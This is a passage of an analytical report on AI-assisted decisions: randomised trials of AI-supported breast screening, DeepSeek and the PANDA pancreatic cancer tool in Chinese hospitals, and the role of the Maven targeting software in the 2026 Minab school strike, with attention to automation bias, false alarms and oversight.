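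Vara's software tagged the 57% of scans that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal". When a radiologist recorded a highly suspicious scan as clear, the software's "safety net" raised an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though in some cases the other radiologist might have caught them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

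The researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the AI, and 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it.

These estimates depend on a large statistical correction. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read all the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This left too many easy scans in the AI group. The researchers dropped their original analysis and adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the scan. Before this adjustment, the recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. After it, the rate was slightly lower in the AI group.

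An adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. If radiologists tended to use the AI viewer when they were rested, for example, their alertness would make the AI look more effective than it was. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the groups, including those nobody measured. PRAIM therefore shows that AI-supported reading went well in ordinary clinics, but cannot prove that the AI caused the higher detection rate. The researchers ran several checks for remaining bias and found none, and MASAI's similar result makes a causal effect more likely.

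The "normal" tag clearly changed how radiologists used their time. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with the tag, 30 seconds for scans without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds for scans with an alert. The tag may also have made them less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or one in 7,700. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated the same way, or one in 4,300. Automation bias could explain this difference, but with so few cancers it could also be chance, or radiologists may have moved odd-looking scans to their usual software.

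### Why it went better than benefit fraud detection

Transpara was trained on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for the cancers, whereas the Dutch risk model was trained on the tax authority's own judgements, including wrong ones. Some of Transpara's training images were earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer, so it could learn to detect signs that they had overlooked. Before MASAI began, researchers had tested the same version on old scans, and it had given a score of 10 to between 87% and 90% of the cancers that screening had detected.

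The task was also much narrower, because the software only had to check one type of image for signs of one disease. Its marks gave the radiologist a specific place to look, while Dutch officials got only a score.

AI and radiologists also seem to miss different cancers. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes another Swedish study, in which the radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers. Two radiologists found 250 of them, the AI alone found 246, and one radiologist plus the AI found 261.

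Finally, a wrong score had limited consequences. At least one radiologist read every scan, a score that was too high only added a second reader, and even a mistaken recall led to more tests before any treatment. In the experiment with deliberately wrong AI suggestions, radiologists often went along with them. Radiologists in MASAI could still be misled this way, but they first looked at the scan without the AI's marks, and hospitals later learned which recalls had been justified. Detection with AI was 20% higher in the first analysis and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think radiologists may have learned to use the system better, partly through feedback on their recalls.

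### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused a woman any trouble, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment she did not need. The worry is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In MASAI, radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI support and 45 without. In PRAIM, the most common type of in situ cancer accounted for more than half of the estimated increase in detection, and the rise in invasive cancers was too small to rule out chance.

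Hernström and colleagues reply that 53 of MASAI's 76 additional cancers were invasive and that AI support did not increase the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also thinks the additional cancers point to a real benefit.

If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and the margin of uncertainty allows for a reduction of about 33 at most. By this rough check, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later, or never. Early detection can help patients in the first two cases and harms them in the third. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish these cases, because cancers found early should be missing from the next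 round. Until then, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found is hard to interpret, because overdiagnosed cancers also increase that share.

### Other scanners and other women

MASAI used one make of scanner, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre. The researchers did not record ethnicity, although official statistics class up to 35% of the target population as immigrants. AI-supported screening may also be worse at detecting some tumours, such as invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers with AI support and 40 without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

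The share of scans that get a high score can also differ from place to place. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* tested Transpara on women's first screenings in Australia. There, 10.6% of scans got a score of 10, compared with 7.2% in MASAI, so the same rule would send almost 50% more scans to a second reader. For technical reasons, Transpara gave no score to 296 scans, including those of five women who had cancer.

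*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated a different arrangement, with AI as the second reader of 275,900 mammograms. The share of cases that needed a further human decision rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The arrangement would still save an estimated 24% or more of the work, though the amount varied with the make of scanner.

Software updates raise the same problem. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a hospital that keeps the same threshold after an update may select different scans than before.

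PRAIM partly addresses the concern about transfer. It included five makes of scanner and 119 radiologists, and Vara updated the AI models three times during the study, but it tested a different product from MASAI's. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and that getting started mainly means connecting the software to existing IT systems. The Australian results suggest that a hospital should also compare the scores with its own cancer records before it stops using a second reader.

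### Keeping radiologists in practice

MASAI could not measure loss of skill properly. Because scans were assigned at random to be read with or without AI, its radiologists kept reading large numbers without it throughout the trial. They would lose that practice in a hospital that used AI for every scan. Doctors who used AI routinely in colonoscopies found fewer growths when they worked without it, as described earlier, and the same could happen here. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could make radiologists rely too heavily on AI over time.

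Single reading also affects training. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans alone. Newer radiologists still need to gain that experience, and fewer double readings give them fewer chances to compare their judgement with a colleague's. A hospital could keep a random share of its scans for double reading without AI. This would preserve some practice and show whether the AI-supported readings were still as good, but it would use up part of the time saved.

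### Clearing scans without a radiologist

In MASAI, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 scans that the AI had scored 1 to 7. At 50 scans an hour, that is 100 hours of reading per cancer. Some researchers therefore propose letting AI clear low-risk scans by itself.

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* calculated in 2019 that AI could halve the reading work but would miss 7% of the cancers. A more cautious threshold would have missed 1% and saved only 17% of the work. In MASAI's first analysis, 76% of the scans had scores of 1 to 7, and these scans contained 2.5% of the cancers that radiologists found.

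A trial in Córdoba, Spain, called AITIC tested such a system. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the AI labelled low-risk scans as normal, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to cancer.fr's summary of the 2026 results, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) presents the results as support for the approach, but the company sells the software that AITIC used.

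Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these scans, which would have been missed. But they also recalled 1,905 women because of these scans, raising about 94 false alarms for each cancer they found. This is the strongest argument for letting AI clear scans alone, even though a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm.

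However, the AI probably missed more than 20 cancers. That figure includes only those that a radiologist noticed, in many cases after seeing the "normal" tag. The rest would emerge as interval cancers, and in the comparison of software versions, fewer than half of interval cancers got the top risk score. A radiologist might not have done better. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), a study in Switzerland, found that 69% of interval cancers left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight.

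A randomised trial could not easily settle whether AI-only clearing is safe. If MASAI's six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 had all gone unread and become interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have risen from 1.55 to about 1.70 per 1,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need more than a million women in each group. Even EDITH, a UK trial of AI in breast screening described in The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*, has only 700,000 women in total.

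A paired trial like AITIC is more efficient because each scan goes through both procedures, so researchers can count the cancers that radiologists find in scans the AI has cleared. They would also have to follow the women screened for at least two years to find the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Programmes would need to decide in advance how many missed cancers they would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms and less work, and report results separately by scanner, age group and tumour type.

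Hospitals would then have to keep checking the cleared scans. If radiologists read a random 10,000 of them each year, they would expect to find about two cancers at MASAI's rate. That is too few for them to notice if the rate doubled, but if a new scanner or software update raised it tenfold, they would find about 20.

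## AI diagnosis in Chinese hospitals

Top hospitals in China began using DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, less than a month after its release and before most studies of its medical accuracy were done, whereas many Swedish regions are introducing AI-supported breast screening after a large randomised trial. PANDA, a tool from the technology company Alibaba for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans, was tested much more than DeepSeek before hospitals used it. Its use in a hospital in Ningbo, a city south of Shanghai, shows that even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when a disease is rare.

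### How DeepSeek spread

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025 and let anyone download, adapt and use it for free. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements about it. The first came on 10 February, and within a month 33 hospitals had made one. By late June, 48 of the 100 hospitals had announced 58 deployments. At least 300 hospitals nationwide were using DeepSeek's models by early March, according to Shen's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*.

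Of the 58 deployments, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with medical records, 28 with appointments and 23 with choosing treatments or drugs. Many had several purposes. But an announcement does not show how often doctors use a system. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a newsletter issue about Chinese state bodies and companies in general, reports that ready-made machines running DeepSeek attracted few repeat customers.

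### What the hospitals published

Hospitals said they had tested the model before deployment in 21 of the 58 deployments. They gave results for 13 of those 21 and did not describe the method or the test cases for any of them. Jiang and colleagues compared the hospitals' accuracy figures with those in published studies.

| Task | Reported by hospitals | Found in studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–92.5% |
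| Treatment and drugs | 85–95% | 64–87% |

The hospitals' 100% is the share of disease-free tissue samples that the model correctly called healthy. A model that called every sample healthy would get the same score, so the figure does not measure how many diseased samples would be missed.

None of the studies tested a hospital's own system, so the gap between the columns does not prove that hospitals exaggerated. The studies are also weak evidence because most used simulated patients and half had no more than 21 cases. If a model diagnoses 19 of 21 cases correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 98%. Zhang et al. (2026) likewise describe the research on DeepSeek in medicine as mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

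Chinese researchers warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that hospitals were adopting AI "too fast, too soon". The South China Morning Post quotes their concern about "plausible but factually incorrect outputs". They also expected AI to give doctors more work when time is short, since doctors have to check a fluent answer before relying on it. This check is more important because language models tend to give a specific answer even when every option is wrong.

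Sometimes the doctor is wrong. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a doctor who was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question his treatment. He looked up the medical guideline, found that it had changed, and realised that he had made the mistake. He could settle the disagreement because the guideline didn't depend on his memory or the model.

### How PANDA reads a scan

Pancreatic cancer seldom causes symptoms until it is advanced, and only about 10% of patients survive for five years. China had 118,700 new cases and 106,300 deaths in 2022 (Caixin, 2025). Radiologists usually look for the cancer on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes tumours stand out. Hospitals also take many scans without dye, for example to examine the lungs, but early pancreatic tumours are very hard to see on them. PANDA, an AI model, checks these plain scans, so patients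 don't need an extra test.

*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team that included Alibaba researchers trained a model called PANDA on scans from 3,208 patients. A radiologist outlined each tumour on a scan taken with dye, and software transferred the outline to a plain scan of the same patient. PANDA first locates the pancreas and then looks for a lesion, an area of abnormal tissue. If it finds one, it outlines the lesion and estimates whether it is cancer.

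PANDA and 33 radiologists read plain scans of 291 patients. PANDA identified 92.6% of the cancers, while the radiologists identified 58.5% on average. When the radiologists read the scans again at least a month later with PANDA's results, they identified 79%. This was still fewer than PANDA found alone, which fits the earlier finding that people often lose part of a better AI's advantage. Pancreatic cancer was also far more common in this test than it would be in screening, with 37% of the patients having the disease.

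### Why most alerts are wrong

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose PANDA has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 99.9%, and 13 of 100,000 people scanned have pancreatic cancer. PANDA would flag about 12 of the 13, but it would also flag 0.1% of the other 99,987, or about 100 people. Only about 12 of its 112 alerts, or roughly one in nine, would be correct.

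Overall accuracy hides this problem. PANDA would classify 99.9% of the scans in the example correctly, but so would a model that never raised an alert, and that model would miss all 13 cancers. Small changes in specificity also have a large effect. At 99% specificity, PANDA would flag 1,000 people without cancer, and only one alert in 84 would be correct.

How common the disease is matters just as much. If 1% of the people scanned had cancer, the same sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 99.9% would make about nine in ten alerts correct. This is why some researchers outside China prefer to screen only people at high risk.

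Cao and colleagues made almost the same calculation and expected 11 correct alerts and 100 false alarms per 100,000 scans. They point out that this would still be better than mammography, where they say 4.4% of positive results turn out to be cancer. The table compares the illustration with figures from two places that used PANDA.

| | Scans | Alerts | Cancers among them | Share of alerts that were right |
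|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100,000 | 112 | 12 | 11% |
| Shanghai study, first group | 16,420 | about 75 | about 42 | 56% |
| Ningbo hospital, to January 2026 | over 180,000 | about 1,400 | about 24 | under 2% |

The Shanghai alerts were right more often mainly because cancer was about 20 times as common as in the illustration. The patients were at a centre for pancreatic disease, and some were already seriously ill.

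The sensitivity and specificity in the illustration come from the same study, but they measure how well PANDA detects any pancreatic lesion, including harmless cysts. In the first Shanghai group, the figures for lesions were only 84.6% and 99.0%. The researchers then improved the model and tested it on another 4,110 patients, which gave the specificity of 99.9%. That figure excludes alerts that turned out to show other disease in or near the pancreas. For cancer alone, the specificity could be as low as 99.7% within the margin of uncertainty, which would raise the false alarms in the illustration from 100 to 300.

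PANDA's score for a single patient also needs careful interpretation. *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈, 2026), which is based largely on interviews with Alibaba's developers, describes a 75-year-old woman who had a chest scan in Shanghai. The scan showed no tumour, but PANDA detected an unusually wide duct in her pancreas and put the risk of a lesion at 75%. Doctors called her back and found a very early cancer. But 71% of the patients in PANDA's training data had a lesion, compared with about 1% in the first Shanghai group. Unless the developers corrected for this difference, a score of 75% overstates the risk for a typical hospital patient.

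### What happened in Ningbo

Doctors at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University began using PANDA in a clinical trial in November 2024. The tool analyses scans that doctors have ordered for other reasons. Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, and his team review the high-risk scans and call patients in for more tests if necessary.

In January 2026, Wang's *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* reported that PANDA had raised about 1,400 alerts, and that doctors thought about 300 of them needed follow-up. The other 1,100 amount to 0.6% of all scans, six times the false-alarm rate that a specificity of 99.9% implies. Some of these alerts may have shown real conditions that needed no further tests. Zhu told Wang that PANDA sometimes flags pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

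Only about one alert in 58 led to a cancer diagnosis, but doctors' review raised the rate to about one in 12 among the cases they selected for follow-up. The doctors had roughly 100 alerts a month to check, about as many cases as the Dutch risk model sent to officials, but PANDA also marked the suspicious area for them. In the first Shanghai group, radiologists could easily rule out 70 of the 76 false alarms that did not point to any disease in or near the pancreas.

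Reviewing the alerts was not enough. Zhu said the hospital lacked the staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up. Some patients also distrust such calls because they suspect the hospital only wants their money. Xinhua's *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026) describes a patient in Jiaxing who nearly hung up because he thought the call was a scam. Qiu Sijun, a retired bricklayer in Ningbo, did come back. *改写着『生死簿』* (郜 and 张, 2026) reports that he was puzzled because his scan report had not mentioned a tumour. Surgeons removed it, and he has had no sign of cancer since.

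Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, worries that hundreds of people in Ningbo were frightened and had unnecessary tests. Review by doctors limits this harm, because they considered follow-up necessary for only about 300 people. His concern still applies to most of those 300, although some may have had other conditions worth treating.

It is unclear how many cancers PANDA missed in Ningbo. To find out, the hospital would have to follow the patients PANDA did not flag. A miss changes little for most of them, since their doctors had ordered the scan for another reason. A miss would do more harm if doctors began to treat the absence of an alert as proof of a healthy pancreas.

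### Counting the benefit

Doctors would have found some of the cancers PANDA detects without it. *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer* (Qian, March 2025) reported six early cancers among 40,000 patients in Ningbo, only two of which were invisible in routine examinations. The two Shanghai groups included 76 patients with the most common type of pancreatic cancer, and PANDA detected two of these cancers that doctors had missed at first.

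The latest figures from Ningbo are much higher. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a local newspaper report based on an interview with Alibaba's cancer screening team, gives 84 cancers from more than 240,000 scans by early August 2026. The roughly 60,000 scans added since January yielded about 60 of those cancers, more than seven times the earlier rate. The hospital may have started to count cancers that doctors already suspected.

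夏 also mentions a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screening group survived for at least a year, compared with 49% in the control group. Survival figures like these can make screening look better than it is. Suppose that, without screening, a man would notice symptoms and be diagnosed in January 2028, then die that June. If screening finds his cancer in January 2027 and he still dies in June 2028, he survives for 17 months after diagnosis instead of five, without living any longer. Statisticians call this *lead-time bias*. Some of the benefit is probably real, because surgeons can remove many early tumours. To measure it, researchers would have to compare deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among similar people who were not offered it.

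A study of doctors who use PANDA should finish in August 2027, according to Syfrah (2024), a website that copies trial registrations. The study's main outcome is how well the doctors detect cancer, so it will not settle whether patients live longer. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave PANDA "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up the agency's review of a product (China Daily) but is not an approval.

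Alibaba also has tools for stomach, bowel, liver and oesophageal cancer, and wants to check a single scan for many diseases. This could find more cancers, but each added test would produce more false alarms. If seven tests each had a specificity of 99.9% and made unrelated mistakes, they would flag about 700 of every 100,000 healthy people. At 99% each, they would flag about 6,800.

### Rules for doctors and software

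China's national trial rules for online medicine, *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), do not allow AI to replace the physician in an online consultation. Online care is mainly for follow-up visits, and patients must provide records of an existing diagnosis. If a patient's condition has changed, the doctor must end the consultation and send the patient to a hospital.

The rules responded to abuses on websites where customers chose a drug first and got a matching prescription afterwards, sometimes from AI software (*互联网诊疗监管细则公布*, 2022). In August 2023, Beijing's health authorities proposed banning AI-generated online prescriptions (Liang, 2023). In February 2025, while DeepSeek was spreading, Hunan province announced that using AI to generate prescriptions was "strictly prohibited", according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025).

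These bans don't stop a doctor from asking a model for advice and then writing the prescription personally. A doctor who copies the model's suggestion without thinking would appear to comply. To detect this, inspectors would need records of what the model suggested, how often doctors changed it and how long they took. Fujian province has the beginnings of such a system in the province-wide platform that its health authorities run to monitor online care under 福建省卫生健康委员会's *福建省互联网诊疗监管实施办法（试行）* (2024).

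Liability is less settled. In *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (2025), Wang and Zhou consider China's regulation of medical AI insufficient. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no malpractice dispute over a hospital's use of DeepSeek. The lack of known disputes is weak evidence of safety, because a patient's file may show only the doctor's decision, and a patient harmed by a model's bad advice might never learn that the doctor had used it. Jiang and colleagues found only one hospital that said it made physicians responsible for the final decision.

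### The case for moving quickly

Delay also harms patients, particularly where specialists are scarce. 陈 describes a man in his thirties who went to an emergency department with back and abdominal pain. Doctors saw a slipped disc on his scan and treated it. Seven hours later his condition suddenly worsened, and they discovered a tear in the wall of his aorta, the body's largest artery. Alibaba's iAorta tool later detected the tear on the original scan. According to 陈, iAorta cut the share of these tears that doctors initially missed from 48.8% to 4.8%, and the average time to diagnosis from 4.3 hours to 1.7. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports the developers' own results for their liver cancer tool, which they say cut reading time by 27% and found 15 tumours that doctors had overlooked among more than 10,000 patients.

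Radiologists who do not specialise in the pancreas probably have the most to gain from PANDA. Some trainees in the 2023 study identified only 17% to 35% of the cancers on their own, but with PANDA's help trainees performed nearly as well as specialists. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego who was not involved in the research, told Wang that some of the tumours should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. She also thought the tool could be a valuable backstop where specialists are scarce. A clinic in rural Yunnan is testing PANDA.

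Workload also affects how well doctors can check an AI's findings. In China Youth Daily's *AI takes on rising role in healthcare*, a doctor recalls that a single lung scan used to take him more than 20 minutes. With AI, his department interprets scans for about 600 patients a day, which at the old speed would take at least 25 doctors working eight hours each. The time they now have to check each scan properly depends on how many doctors share the work.

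In November 2025, China's National Health Commission and four other authorities published a plan for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care by 2030, including village clinics. Larger hospitals would widely use AI to read scans and support doctors' decisions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). The plan also sets 2030 as the target for largely completing the technical standards, as 环球网's *促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务* reports, so many clinics could be using AI well before the standards are ready.

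A village clinic has no department like Zhu's to review its alerts. The plan supports AI in county medical groups, which link small clinics to a larger hospital where specialists could review alerts from many clinics remotely. Follow-up would still need staff and scanners. Chinese hospitals perform more than 100 million plain CT scans a year, according to 陈. At Ningbo's rates, running PANDA on all of them would produce about 780,000 alerts a year, and about 170,000 patients would need further tests to find about 13,000 cancers.

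## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

Before the United States fired missiles at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, some military staff reportedly relied on software to warn them if the information about a target was out of date. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as a check. Doctors in Ningbo, by contrast, had about 100 alerts a month to check, and each alert gave them a scan to look at. No public account shows that an AI model identified the Minab school as a target or gave it a confidence score.

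### The attack and the death toll

The strike took place on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against the country. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The officials said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds.

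Accounts of the death toll differ. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp's Antiwar.com article *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, also gives 156 dead, including 73 boys and 47 girls. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

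Other Iranian figures are higher. Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women's Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives an official toll of 168 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). A panel of UN experts gave the highest figure for children, more than 160, citing other reports in the first days after the strike, according to Global News. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes a journalist who objected that every number came from the Iranian regime, but Human Rights Watch matched some names on the published lists with details on body bags and caskets. The figure of 156 is probably the most reliable because it includes a breakdown of the victims.

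### A school with a military label

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

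At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. A reviewer had caught the error, but this had no effect. In the formula for when review is worthwhile, the share of errors caught (d) should therefore include only those whose correction reaches the record that later decisions depend on.

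Iranian business listings were another clue, besides the analyst's note. Albergotti (2026) mentions in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in them. Former military officials told him the compound was probably on a list of targets that the United States had built up over decades. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains that list, and military lawyers examine it. The officials said Centcom would have removed the site if anyone had identified it as a school.

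A proposed target passes through several stages of assessment, which the military calls the *kill chain*. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. This many reviewers should catch most errors, provided they look at different evidence. But if they all start from the same database entry, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target without learning that the building is now a school. Albergotti reports that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt them unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

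### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System is planning software from the US company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. According to Albergotti, it also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and compare the munitions and fuel each strike would need.

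In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. The school was listed in Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven may have helped give the site a high priority, but the misidentification came from the military's records.

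Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, though the officials who described the inquiry could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies.

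This misunderstanding is dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date. If software flags 80% of the outdated entries, it misses four, and the chance that an unflagged entry is outdated falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If the software doesn't look for outdated entries, that chance stays at 2%, but an unflagged entry looks the same on the screen.

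Staff who know that the software makes no such check might find 12 of the 20 errors and miss eight. If they believed that it did, they might look less carefully and find only four, missing 16. This is also automation bias, and it would double the number of wrong strikes even though the software had done exactly what its makers promised.

### A thousand targets and one civilian-harm officer

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to complete the target list. The time pressure affected the last checks, but it cannot explain why the record stayed wrong for about nine years after the walls went up. The building was a fixed target, so analysts could have checked it at any point in those years.

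The Pentagon had also lost many of the people whose job was to look for civilians. The Biden administration expanded its civilian harm mitigation teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and find less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting staff across several teams by roughly 90%. Centcom's team shrank from 10 people to one.

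Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or little more than a week for ten people and about three months for one.

Bloomberg says it is unclear whether this review would have raised doubts about the site. It seems fairly likely that it would have, because a civilian-harm specialist starts by asking who is near the target, and public sources placed a school there. The review would also have involved someone who did not rely entirely on the site's military classification.

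### Competing explanations

Within two weeks of the strike, the New York Times reported a preliminary US finding that American forces were responsible. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, Centcom officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. In an article published a week later, Albergotti blames the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare far more images and documents than people can.

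The officials in Bloomberg's report instead described smaller failures that added up: outdated intelligence, hurried planning, the cuts to civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. Later headlines emphasized AI more than the officials had. For example, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts AI first and says US forces relied on it heavily.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Albergotti mainly addresses whether AI produced the error, while Bloomberg's officials also consider whether trust in the software stopped people from looking for errors. Palantir's denial is compatible with both, since staff can rely too much on a program that works as designed. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on what went wrong inside Centcom, because some of its sources took part in the inquiry and Albergotti wrote before it had got far. But all these sources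 have interests. Palantir wants to protect its contracts, and military officials may prefer to share the blame with a supplier or with Hegseth.

Maven's records could settle much of this. They should show what staff saw when they approved the site, how the site got onto the first-day list, and whether anyone opened a recent image.

### An unpublished inquiry

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

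The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff in October that they intended to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. The claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike therefore still depends on what unnamed officials told Bloomberg.

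The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the explosion to a US attack when he testified to the House of Representatives in May.

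### Legal and political costs

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had failed to do this at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use it in later cases. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

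AI-assisted targeting may raise the legal standard for verification, because faster tools make more checks feasible. If software can compare a ten-year-old image with last week's in seconds, a commander can hardly claim there was no time to do so.

Pressure from Congress began in March, when more than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth how much the military had used AI in the strikes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers called for the findings again in July. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school strike and the dismantled safeguards. More than 70 Democrats sent another letter in October.

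The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit its report to the committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft would also compel the report's release. Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats plan broad investigations of the war once they take control of Congress in January 2027. Relatives of the victims are suing the United States for compensation, and a court in Tehran held the first hearing in late November.

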